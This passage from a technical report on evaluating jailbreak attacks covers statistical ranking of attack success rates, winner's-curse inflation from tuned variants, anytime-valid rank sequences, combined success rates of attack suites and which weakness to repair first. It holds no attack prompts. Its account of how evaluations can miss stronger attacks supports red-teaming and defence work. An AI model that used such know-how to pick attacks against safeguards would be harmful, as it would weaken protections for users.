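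A large evaluation could measure whether the correction loses too much precision. Researchers would run ten attacks on 5,000 prompts, enough to settle the order of any two attacks whose scores differ by more than about 2.5 points. They would then draw 200 of those prompts at random, apply each ranking method, compare its output with the full results, and repeat this many times. For each method they would record how often it put a weaker attack ahead, how much weaker that attack was, and how often it missed a gap large enough to change a repair. Every draw would use the same judge, so the test would measure only sampling error.

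The critics would have the better case for evaluations of that size if uncorrected tests mostly erred on gaps of two or three points while the correction hid many gaps of ten. The extra prompts would be worth running if uncorrected tests often misordered attacks whose true gap was large enough to matter. On the arithmetic alone, this second result looks unlikely for pairs chosen in advance, and more likely for reports that pick out their most striking comparisons afterwards.

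## When attacks are tuned or results are checked during the evaluation

Rank intervals assume that the evaluator fixed the list of attacks beforehand and analysed the results once. Many evaluations meet neither condition. A developer may try twenty versions of an attack on the test prompts and enter only the best one, or an evaluator may watch the scores come in and stop when the order looks clear. Either practice can make false claims much more common than the stated 5%, and correcting for the number of attacks in the table doesn't fix this.

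### Variants that never reach the table

Suppose attack V is the highest-scoring of 20 variants, attack W has a single version, and every version has a true ASR of 0.50. On 100 prompts with independent errors, W is expected to score 0.50 and V 0.593. A difference between the two is significant at the 5% level if it reaches 0.139, which is 1.96 times the standard error of 0.071. An attack with only one version would wrongly reach that lead over W 2.5% of the time, but V does so 21% of the time. The rank intervals for V and W are wrong in about a fifth of evaluations because the calculation leaves out the scores of the other 19 variants.

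Real variants often share most of their text, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller than it would be for independent variants. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that pools of 105 to 111 candidate prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent draws. If V's 20 variants behaved like three, its expected score would be 0.542 and it would wrongly beat W about 6% of the time.

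Relying on such a low number would be risky. In the same preprint, the best of 100 prompts, chosen on 100 items, scored 8.8 points too high on one task. The standard error of each score was at most five points, so it would take about 16 independent draws to inflate the best score that much. Counting every variant as independent is no safer, because in the preprint this correction overshot so far that reporting the raw score was better.

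Some attacks search for a working version separately on each prompt. They would repeat that search on any new prompt, so the search is part of the attack and counts towards its attempt budget. Hidden selection arises only when the developer uses results on the test prompts to choose which version to enter.

### Entering every variant or tuning on separate prompts

One remedy is to put all 20 variants in the table, which takes no extra runs if the developer kept the results. The evaluator only needs to compare each variant with W, not rank the variants against one another. Bonferroni's correction over those 20 comparisons requires a lead of 0.21.

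The other remedy is to choose the variant V using one set of prompts, then compare it with W on a different set. The ordinary threshold applies because V is fixed before the comparison.

| Procedure | V's expected score | Lead V needs | Chance of wrongly ranking V above W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the best of 20, chosen on the same 100 prompts | 0.593 | 0.14 | 21% |
| Enter all 20 and correct for 20 comparisons | 0.593 for the best | 0.21 | at most 2.5% |
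| Choose on 50 prompts, compare on the other 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5% |
| Choose on 100 other prompts, compare on these 100 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 2.5% |

With only 100 prompts in total, the two remedies need almost the same lead. But entering every variant works only if the developer wrote all of them before seeing any results. A developer who writes the second version to fix the first one's failures is fitting the attack to those prompts, and no correction for the number of variants accounts for that. Testing the final version on separate prompts works no matter how the developer arrived at it. An evaluator who keeps a private set of prompts doesn't need to know how many variants an outside developer tried.

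Neither remedy makes the comparison fair to W. If V wins on separate prompts, it is stronger, but perhaps only because someone spent a week tuning it. W might have gained as much from the same effort. The evaluator has to decide what tuning each attack may have before comparing them, as with the number of attempts per prompt.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, build the tuning effort into the definition of the true score. They study language models whose users search for better instructions, and they define performance as a function of the tuning budget B:

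θ(B) = the average score on a new item of whatever version the tuner returns with budget B.

The average is taken over new items and over repetitions of the tuning on new development data, so it describes the tuning procedure. The highest score in the log describes only one version, which may have scored well by luck. An evaluator could compare two attacks at the same value of B.

The SIREN protocol estimates a narrower quantity. It starts after tuning has finished and needs a pool of evaluation items that the tuner never used.

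1. Freeze the shortlist of versions that survived the tuning.
2. Split the evaluation pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Use the scoring half to give each version a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores.
4. Average the versions' scores on the held-out half with those weights.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.

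The interval comes from a bootstrap over items, which doesn't require running the tuner again. Each item affects the estimate directly when it is in a held-out half, and indirectly when it is in a scoring half and shifts the weights. SIREN adds up both effects for each item. It then multiplies each item's total by a random normal number, and repeats this step 2,000 times with new numbers to see how much the estimate would vary with other items. In each repetition, an item gets the same random number for every system and budget, which preserves the correlation that shared items create. The largest deviation across all systems and budgets then gives intervals that hold simultaneously.

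The temperature τ strongly affects the estimate for attacks. In the main experiments τ is 1, which gives nearly equal weights when scores lie between 0 and 1. With one variant at 0.70 and nineteen at 0.50, the strongest would get a weight of 6%, compared with 5% under equal weighting, and the estimate would be about 0.51. An attacker would use the strongest variant, so an evaluator would want an estimate much closer to 0.70. Lowering τ to 0.02 would put almost all the weight on that variant, but the guarantee holds only if the weights change smoothly with the scores, and a very low temperature comes close to picking the winner outright. In a simulation with near ties, 95% intervals based on a hard choice of winner contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's intervals.

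The same issue affects the main results. Zhang and colleagues tuned eleven models with two tuning methods and four budgets on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro. On average, the highest score in the evaluation pool exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and the tuning method. But the reference uses SIREN's own soft weights, so it is close to an average over the shortlist, and a strong version would beat it even without luck. Choosing the winner on one half of the pool and scoring it on the other, again with ten splits, removes the luck, and the winner's score still exceeded the reference by 0.1 to 2.3 points. The difference between these two excesses, 0.7 to 0.9 points, is a better estimate of the winner's curse here. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

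SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the completed search, so the interval doesn't reflect the possibility that another tuning run would have produced a different shortlist. For comparing attacks, SIREN is most useful when the evaluator must use a single pool of unused prompts both to choose among variants and to score them. If the developer has already settled on one version, scoring it on fresh prompts is simpler.

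### Tuning over many rounds

Developers usually tune attacks in rounds, keeping a change if it raises the score. Hu and Tang show that the score becomes increasingly inflated when every round uses the same items. In a pre-registered experiment, models rewrote their own instructions for up to 20 rounds. When selection used 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on 600 separate questions. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. With 16 items, the inflation relative to the starting instruction's own error averaged 9.1 points for versions kept in the first round and reached 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds.

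The reported gain can be entirely overstatement. When a model started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 items reported gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On the separate questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. A widely used instruction optimizer, also starting from a good instruction and using 16 validation items, reported a gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

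Requiring a significant result before keeping a change didn't solve the problem. On one of the tasks, loops that required McNemar's test at the 5% level ended 7.4 points lower for one model and 12.3 points lower for another than loops that kept any apparent improvement. The test's 5% error rate also doesn't hold in such a loop, because it applies to one fixed candidate on fresh items, and the loop tests the best of four candidates on items that earlier rounds have already used.

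Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that played no part in selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as many real gains. Hu and Tang estimate that resolving a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

Hu and Tang's experiments cover instructions for classification and arithmetic, so their effect sizes won't carry over to attacks. The mechanism should still apply, since it depends only on keeping whichever version scores best on a finite set. An attack tuned for many rounds on the same prompts later used to rank it has an advantage that neither its own interval nor a rank interval will show.

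### Checking the results as they arrive

Repeated checking causes a related problem even when nobody tunes anything. If two attacks are equally strong and the evaluator stops at the first significant result of an ordinary 5% test, the chance of finding a false difference is 5% with one check, about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result, and stopping there makes the false result final.

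To measure the effect on full rankings, Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and recomputed fixed-sample rank intervals at 200 equally spaced points, using Holm's correction at a nominal 5% level. At least one statement was false at some point in 30% of runs with the exact McNemar test and in 51% with the normal approximation. With a single planned analysis, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%, so repeated checking caused most of the errors.

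Six exact ties are a severe test, and the rates fell to 4.6% and 11.7% when the closest models were 0.4 points apart. On real results from the twenty highest-scoring models on a public leaderboard, monitored fixed-sample intervals were wrong in at most 4% of runs, excluding one case where the exact test did not suit graded scores. An evaluator who checks only a few times and whose attacks differ clearly therefore faces a lower risk of error than 51%. But evaluators don't know beforehand whether their attacks are tied, and close results tempt people to keep checking.

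### How rank confidence sequences work

Khosravi and Huo's alternative, the rank confidence sequence, gives every entry a set of ranks that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. It measures the evidence that A is stronger than B by the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and, before each prompt, stakes a fixed fraction λ of their current wealth on A. That wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ if only A succeeds and by 1 − λ if only B succeeds, and it stays the same if both succeed or both fail.

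If A is no stronger than B, every bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never rises above one. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every prompt and stop for any reason while the error rate stays at or below 5%, which an ordinary p-value does not guarantee.

In the five-attack example, A alone succeeded on 43 prompts and B alone on 23. With λ = 0.25 the final wealth is

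1.25⁴³ × 0.75²³ = 19.7.

The best λ depends on the unknown gap, so the method averages the wealth of five gamblers with fractions from 0.03 to 0.5. The average is only 7.1. Averaging yields less wealth than a single fraction that happens to suit the data, but a single badly chosen fraction can fail to detect a small gap however long the evaluation runs.

To get ranks, the method applies the partitioning principle, testing every possible order of the attacks at each check. Each order contradicts certain claims. The order B, C, A, D, E, for example, contradicts the claim that A is stronger than B. If that order were true, the gamblers betting on the claims it contradicts would all face fair or unfavourable bets, so the average of their wealths would also obey Ville's inequality, however the attacks' results depend on one another. The method permanently removes an order once its average reaches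 20, so with at least 95% probability the true order is never removed. Each attack's rank set comes from the remaining orders.

A computer can check every order directly for up to about eight entries. For more entries, Khosravi and Huo use integer programming or a faster shortcut that may confirm fewer differences. Bonferroni's correction is a simpler substitute that can be calculated by hand, but it is sometimes weaker. Five attacks make twenty ordered pairs, so each pair's wealth has to reach 20 × 20, or 400.

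### The cost in power

With only 200 prompts, the freedom to check at any time is expensive. A standard error of 0.04 for A against C corresponds to A alone succeeding on 48 prompts and C alone on 20, which gives an average wealth of 88. The wealth for C over D is above 400, and for D over E it is around 200. If no wealth was higher at an earlier check, the Bonferroni version gives these intervals:

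| Attack | One planned analysis | Valid at every check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 2 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 to 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 to 5 |

Removing whole orders does not narrow the intervals of the top three either, because the order that puts A third has an average wealth of only about 10.

Khosravi and Huo describe the loss of power as small, and on larger sets it is. After 2,000 simulated items with two tied pairs among six models, their method confirmed an average of 12.79 of 13 true differences, compared with 12.98 for a single planned analysis. On the twenty leading models, it matched or beat the strongest fixed-sample method halfway through five of six public tests and trailed by four points on the sixth. A quarter of the way through, it trailed by up to eight points.

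These tests have between 817 and 14,042 items. The closest match to an attack evaluation is the first quarter of the smallest test, about 200 items. After those items, with all 395 models on the leaderboard, the method had confirmed 19% of the true differences and the fixed-sample method had confirmed 35%. The real-data results are also about the models' order on the full test, which becomes certain as the unseen items run out. The method uses this to overtake the fixed-sample method late in a test, but an evaluator making claims about new prompts can't benefit from it.

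For a small evaluation, a few planned checks may be the better choice. An evaluator who runs five scheduled checks, each at the 1% level, keeps the overall error rate at about 5%. With five attacks, the critical value rises from 2.73 to 3.25, so the lead required at the last check is 0.130. A's lead over C still exceeds this, and the final rank intervals are the same as with one planned analysis. However, the evaluator cannot add an unplanned check or continue past 200 prompts.

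Khosravi and Huo tried a test with ten planned checks on twenty simulated models. In 56% of runs, it settled which models belonged in the top three, compared with 99% for their own method. They attribute the gap to the fixed schedule and to the test's inability to use the finite size of the benchmark. Only the fixed schedule would matter for claims about new prompts.

Even with a small sample, their method also lets the evaluator stop running an attack as soon as the question about that attack is answered, and the guarantee still holds. In the simulation with twenty models, deciding which models were in the top three this way took 22% of the runs in a full evaluation, while stopping all models at the same time took 84%. When some attacks need far more resources to run than others, dropping the weak ones early could save a lot.

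### What the sequences do not cover

The guarantee requires the list of attacks to be fixed before the first result. Adding a sixth attack would change the set of possible orders and every average computed from it. Khosravi and Huo mention reserving part of the error allowance for attacks added later, but they don't develop the idea. An attack that someone rewrites after seeing scores midway through the evaluation is a new entry, so the method doesn't correct for hidden selection.

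Earlier results must not influence which prompt comes next either. If an evaluator notices that A and B differ mainly on fraud requests and then runs more of those, the guarantee no longer holds. Every attack still in the comparison has to run on every prompt, and an attack that has dropped out can't return.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* handles a different kind of repetition, in which the evaluator reruns the same full benchmark and checks the results after each run. Its claims cover only average performance on those items, so they account for prediction noise but not for the choice of prompts. It also warns that methods that treat items as a stream of independent draws can make false claims when the items depend on one another, as turns in a conversation do. For attacks, this is another reason to combine near-copies of a prompt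 into one unit before placing any bets.

### Choosing prompts to find the best attack quickly

Adaptive allocation deliberately breaks the rule about prompts. It is attractive when runs are expensive, because running a hopeless attack on 200 prompts wastes most of those runs. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) proposes PULSE, a method that uses a fixed number of model calls to find the single best entry.

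At each step, PULSE picks the entry with the highest optimistic score, which is the entry's current estimate plus a bonus that shrinks as its results accumulate. It then runs that entry on a random batch of items not yet used to test it. PULSE also predicts missing results from patterns in the rest of the table, since models with similar results on many items tend to have similar results on others. These predictions may be wrong, so PULSE adds a correction based on observed results to keep each estimate unbiased. In tests with up to 2,200 models, it needed up to 46% fewer calls than a standard allocation method to find the best model 95% of the time.

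Tolochinsky and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that PULSE finds the best entry, assuming there is only one, and give confidence intervals for the scores but not for the ranks. PULSE returns one winner even when two entries are nearly tied and the budget is too small to separate them, whereas a rank confidence sequence would keep both as possible winners. Each score interval also holds only for one entry and one step chosen in advance, so the winner's interval doesn't account for its selection as the winner. Because most runs go to the leaders, the results provide little information about the order further down. In the five-attack example, PULSE would use most of its calls on A, B and C.

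Adaptively collected data can support rank intervals if the analysis accounts for how the evaluator chose what to collect. Sargent and colleagues do this for platforms that use earlier votes to decide which two models to compare next. They define a target that weights every pair of models equally, so it doesn't change when the platform changes how it chooses pairs. Their data are votes between two answers, not success marks on shared prompts, so the method doesn't transfer directly to ranking attacks.

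With attacks, the evaluator can instead use an adaptive method to search a large pool of attacks and variants on one set of prompts, then freeze the few that remain and rank them on another set. The rank intervals will be valid for that shortlist, but the search may have discarded a stronger attack.

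## Whether a safety decision needs a rank, a strength or a combined risk

A developer needs more than a valid comparison to decide what to do. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with their drug trial, where data can show that more patients survive on a new treatment, but calling it better also requires judging its side effects, cost and access. Likewise, a ranking of attacks supports a decision only if it ranks them by the quantity the decision depends on. That quantity differs between three common decisions: which attacks to keep in a smaller test suite, which weakness to repair first, and whether a model is safe enough to release.

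### Which attacks to keep in a smaller test suite

Running all five attacks on every new version of a model may be too expensive, so suppose the evaluator can keep only two. The simultaneous rank intervals put A in the top two but don't settle whether B or C is the other. B has a higher score than C, but the ranking scores each attack by itself, whereas a suite of two finds a failure whenever either attack succeeds. The relevant measure for the suite is therefore its combined success rate, the share of prompts on which at least one attack in the set succeeds.

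A fails on 40 of the 200 prompts. Suppose B succeeds on 20 of these and C on 30. Then A and B together succeed on 180 prompts, or 90%, and A and C on 190, or 95%. The third-ranked attack adds more than the second because it works more often where A doesn't. (This split raises the standard error of A's lead over C from 0.04 to 0.046. The lead is still about three standard errors, so A still ranks above C.)

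The best pair might not include A. D ranks fourth, with 100 successes, but if it succeeds on all 60 prompts where B fails, B and D together cover every prompt.

Researchers who combine algorithms have found the same effect. In *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016), the algorithm that performed worst alone added the most to a combination of all the others, and the best single algorithm added only the third most. *A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (2022) describes a solver that ranked low in a competition but made an important contribution to a combined portfolio.

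Combined rates have sampling error too. To compare B and C as partners for A, the evaluator can run McNemar's test on the 40 prompts where A fails. The result depends on how many of those prompts both B and C break.

| Broken by both B and C | Only C | Only B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

In every row C adds five percentage points more than B, but only the first row is convincing when the evaluator chose the pair after seeing the results. A safer method is to add a column to the prompt-by-attack table for each of the ten possible pairs, marking a success if either attack succeeded, and to compute simultaneous rank intervals for those columns. The highest combined rate among the ten pairs is also subject to the winner's curse.

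Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured combined rates for different versions of the same attack. They tested two attacks on small open models with 100 prompts and found combined rates 18 to 33 points higher than the best single version's rate. On one model, the best of 36 versions succeeded on 81% of the prompts, and at least one version succeeded on every prompt. They argue that developers should use the combined rate to decide what to patch.

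The gap is real, but it could come from extra attempts rather than from versions having different strengths, because each version ran once per prompt and a set of three therefore had three attempts. In one comparison, three versions scored 19%, 17% and 24%, with a combined rate of 48%. If their successes had been independent of each other, the combined rate would have been 49%. Running the best version three times might have done as well, and would have reached 56% if the attempts were independent. An evaluator choosing a suite should therefore compare A with C against A run twice.

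### Which weakness to repair first

A developer who can repair only one weakness at a time has to choose which to repair first, even if the rank intervals overlap. Berman and colleagues define regret as the strength lost by not choosing the strongest attack. For two attacks whose observed difference has a standard error of 0.04, regret averages less than 0.7 percentage points, even when their ranks can't be separated.

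With more attacks, there are more chances to pick the wrong one. If one attack leads four rivals of equal strength and the errors are independent, the expected regret peaks at about 1.5 points, when the true lead is just under four points.

So a developer doesn't need to separate B from C before acting, and can simply start with the higher score.

Regret measures only the strength of the chosen attack, but stopping the strongest attack doesn't always lower the risk most. Suppose that at least one of B and C also succeeds on each prompt that A breaks. Suppose too that, among the prompts where A fails, C succeeds on 30, including all 20 where B succeeds. The table shows the risk that remains if each repair stops one attack completely and doesn't affect the others.

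| Repaired | Combined success rate of what remains | Highest single ASR that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% |
| A | 95% | 70% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 90% | 80% |
| A and B | 66% | 66% |
| A and C | 70% | 70% |
| B and C | 80% | 80% |

A developer should repair C first if attackers try every attack, because repairing A alone then achieves nothing, but should repair A first if attackers use only the strongest attack available. A developer with time for two repairs should choose A and B in either case, even though neither repair alone lowers the combined rate. The ranks are the same throughout, so they aren't enough to determine which plan is best.

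Real repairs also affect other attacks. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*. For each of ten attack types, they built a defence from examples of that attack and scored the defended model's safety from 0 to 1. ASR and usefulness for defence had a rank correlation of only 0.215. The attack with the highest ASR, 62%, came seventh for usefulness, and one that had never succeeded came second.

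That correlation is very imprecise because it comes from only ten attacks. Its approximate 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so the relationship could be fairly strong. The differences in usefulness were also small in that test. The most useful attack gave a safety score of 0.904 and the one with the highest ASR gave 0.846, so a developer who chose by ASR would have ended up with a score 0.058 lower.

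The loss was larger when Zhou and colleagues chose attacks in sets. On another model, a defence built from the two attacks with the highest ASRs scored 0.57, below the average of 0.62 for five random pairs. Adding one attack at a time, and choosing whichever helped most, produced a pair that scored 0.85. With four attacks, the defence scored 0.86 when they were chosen by ASR and 0.94 when they were chosen by this method. Because the method kept whichever set scored best, its scores may be somewhat too high, for the same reason as a top ASR. But that alone probably doesn't explain the 0.28 difference between the two pairs.

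Scoring each attack by its average contribution didn't solve the problem either. In 90 simulated cases with 20 attacks, Zhou and colleagues ranked attacks by their Shapley values, the average improvement from adding an attack over all possible orders of adding them. Picking the top few recovered roughly 60% to 70% of the possible gain over a random set, while adding attacks one at a time recovered more than 80%. Two attacks that expose the same weakness can both rank highly, and a developer who picks both gains little from the second.

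### Whether a model is safe enough to release

Ranks can't show whether a model is safe to release, because they don't measure how often attacks succeed. Five attacks with ASRs of 0.080, 0.070, 0.066, 0.050 and 0.035 have the same order as A to E, but succeed only a tenth as often. A release decision needs a limit on how often attacks may succeed, and evidence that the true rate is below it.

A corrected score gives that evidence for one attack, but it isn't enough when an attacker can try several. Suppose the developer's limit is 5%, and five attacks each succeed on three of the 200 prompts. The 95% Wilson interval for each attack ends at 4.3%, below the limit. But if no two attacks succeed on the same prompt, an attacker who tries all five succeeds on 15 prompts, a rate of 7.5% with an interval from 4.6% to 12.0%.

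If the evaluator fixed the list of attacks beforehand, the ordinary confidence interval for the combined rate of all the tested attacks needs no correction for the winner's curse, because no attack was selected by its score. But the combined rate is more sensitive to the judge's errors, because false successes accumulate over several attacks just as they do over repeated attempts.

An interval around the combined rate covers only the attacks that the evaluator ran. It applies to untested prompts because the evaluator treats the tested prompts as a random sample from a population, but the attacks are not a random sample. Adding another attack cannot lower the combined rate and may raise it, so a high rate shows that a model is unsafe, but a low rate may mean only that the evaluator didn't try an attack that works.

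Maple and colleagues' results show that the combined success rate can depend heavily on which versions of a single attack are tested. Their 36 versions came from two settings with six values each. Fixing one setting leaves six versions, which together succeeded on between 55% and 96% of the prompts, depending on the value chosen. An evaluator who tested only the least successful group of six could have reported a combined rate of 55% for a model on which all 36 together reached 100%.

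If the five tested attacks and the next one were random draws from one population, then by symmetry the next one would be the strongest of the six with probability one in six. Attackers look for whatever the developer missed, so even this estimate is too optimistic. A test can support claims only about the tested attacks, under the stated threat model.

### Ranks across several target models

Developers often want to know which attacks are strong on many models, but a ranking on one model may not hold on another. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks. Two of them, here called P and Q, had the following ASRs under the language-model judge, with ranks in brackets.

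| Attack | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.22 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 0.36 (3) | 2 |
| Q | 0.30 (1) | 0.32 (7) | 0.50 (1) | 3 |

P has the better average rank, but Q came first on two of the three models and next to last on the other. These per-model ranks would matter to a developer whose product resembles model 3.

P is in the observed top three on every model. To claim that its true rank is also in the top three on every model, the evaluator needs evidence for each model, and the evidence for model 3 is weak. On that model, P succeeded on 18 of 50 prompts and the fourth-placed attack succeeded on 14, a difference of less than one standard error.

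The claim also needs error control across models if the evaluator chose P after seeing the results. Suppose three attacks each belong in the top three on all but one of five models, and the exception is a different model for each attack. If each model's rank intervals have a 5% chance of error, and errors are independent across models, the chance that some attack wrongly qualifies can reach 14%. Using 99% intervals for each model keeps that chance to at most 5% for any pattern of exceptions. In the five-attack example, this raises the required lead from 0.109 to 0.130, the same increase as for five planned checks.

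An evaluator who named one attack before the run doesn't need this correction to claim that the attack is in the top three on every model. If that claim is false, the attack misses the top three on at least one model, and the intervals for that model wrongly put it in the top three at most 5% of the time.

*Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) describes the average rank as perhaps the most common way to compare several algorithms at once. The average rank hides reversals, and its comparison of two entries depends on which others are in the pool. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015), Benavoli, Corani and Mangili use this dependence to argue against tests based on the average rank.

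Suppose attack A ranks first and attack B second on three models, but on a fourth model B ranks first and A ranks fifth, behind C, D and E as well. The average ranks are 2.0 for A and 1.75 for B, so B leads. If the evaluator drops C, D and E, A's average improves to 1.25 while B's stays at 1.75, so A leads even though neither attack's results have changed.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two entries being compared, such as the sign test, which counts how often each one wins. The sign test has almost no power when there are few target models. An attack that wins on all five of five models gets a two-sided p-value of 0.063, so reaching significance at the 5% level requires at least six models. Using several thousand prompts per model wouldn't help, because each model still counts as only one comparison.

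### Predicting the rank on a new model

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini propose a two-level hierarchical framework that keeps the variation between tasks visible instead of averaging it away. Their tasks are datasets or school subjects. For attacks, a task could be a target model.

1. On each of N tasks, build a rank interval for every entry, with an error allowance a.
2. For each entry, sort its N lower limits and take the k-th smallest, then sort its N upper limits and take the k-th largest. Here k is (N + 1) × b/2, rounded down, and b is a second error allowance.

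The result is a prediction interval that contains the entry's true rank on a new task with probability at least 1 − a − b.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the new task comes from the same population as the others, its lower limit is equally likely to take any position among the N + 1 lower limits. It falls below the k-th smallest of the other N with probability at most k/(N + 1), which is no more than b/2. The same holds for the upper limit. The parameter a covers the chance that the new task's rank interval is wrong. With 19 target models and b = 0.2, k is 2, so the method ignores one extreme limit on each side.

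In simulations with ten entries, this method gave much narrower intervals than taking the full range of the task-level intervals. In one setting with b = 0.3, its intervals covered about 32% of the possible range of ranks with 20 tasks and 31% with 60, while the full range grew from 49% to 59%. The method's intervals still contained the true rank on about 91% of new tasks, well above the guaranteed level, which is at most 70%.

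Neuhof and Benjamini also applied it to 44 prediction models on 51 datasets. The public leaderboard, which uses an average score, placed one version of a simple method above five other models, but the prediction intervals placed every version of that method consistently near the bottom. Two of the leading models had identical prediction intervals for different reasons. One had uncertain ranks on most datasets, while the other's ranks were precise on some datasets and uncertain on others.

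More prompts narrow the rank intervals on each task, but they don't necessarily narrow a prediction interval, because an attack's true rank may differ between models. A prediction interval also describes only one attack on one new task, so an interval of 1 to 3 doesn't support the claim that the attack is in the top three on every model.

Both real-data examples used a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, which guarantees only 45% coverage. An informative interval requires b to be at least 2/(N + 1), so an evaluator with four target models and a = 0.05 can guarantee at most 55%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with a = 0.01 and b = 0.04 requires at least 49 models.

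The prediction interval assumes that the tested models and the new one are independent draws from the same population, which is harder to achieve than the required sample size. Evaluators tend to pick models that are popular or free to download, and several of these may come from one company and share training methods. A future model may also have been trained to resist the attacks in the table. The interval is more believable when the tasks are categories of request on one model and the new category resembles those already tested.

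### The case for rank

Ranks are most useful when scores from different tests can't share a scale. If one test counts successes and another grades responses from 0 to 1, the average of their scores would mean little. Even when tests nominally share a scale, a test with a wide spread of scores dominates the average. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) gives this as a reason for averaging ranks instead of raw scores.

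P, for example, had the highest mean ASR of the eight attacks, 0.53, mainly because it succeeded on every prompt on model 2. On the other two models its mean was 0.29, against 0.40 for Q. Ranks limit how much one such model can contribute. They are also unaffected by some errors that distort scores, such as when a judge has the same error rates for every attack.

A rank also directly answers the developer's question of which weakness to fix first. A single team with five weaknesses that take similar effort to fix needs an order of work, so it would have to turn five separate estimates of strength into an order anyway. Simultaneous rank intervals show which parts of that order the data support. In the five-attack example, the team can justify fixing A, B and C before D and E, and can order B and C by convenience.

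This argument depends on the repairs taking about as much work as each other. If repairing B's weakness took three times as long as repairing C's, the team would need to know how much stronger B is, which ranks don't show. The gap between B and C is four percentage points and the gap between C and D is 16, but each counts as one place in the ranking. Neuhof and Benjamini accept that ranks lose this information and suggest publishing score summaries beside rank intervals.
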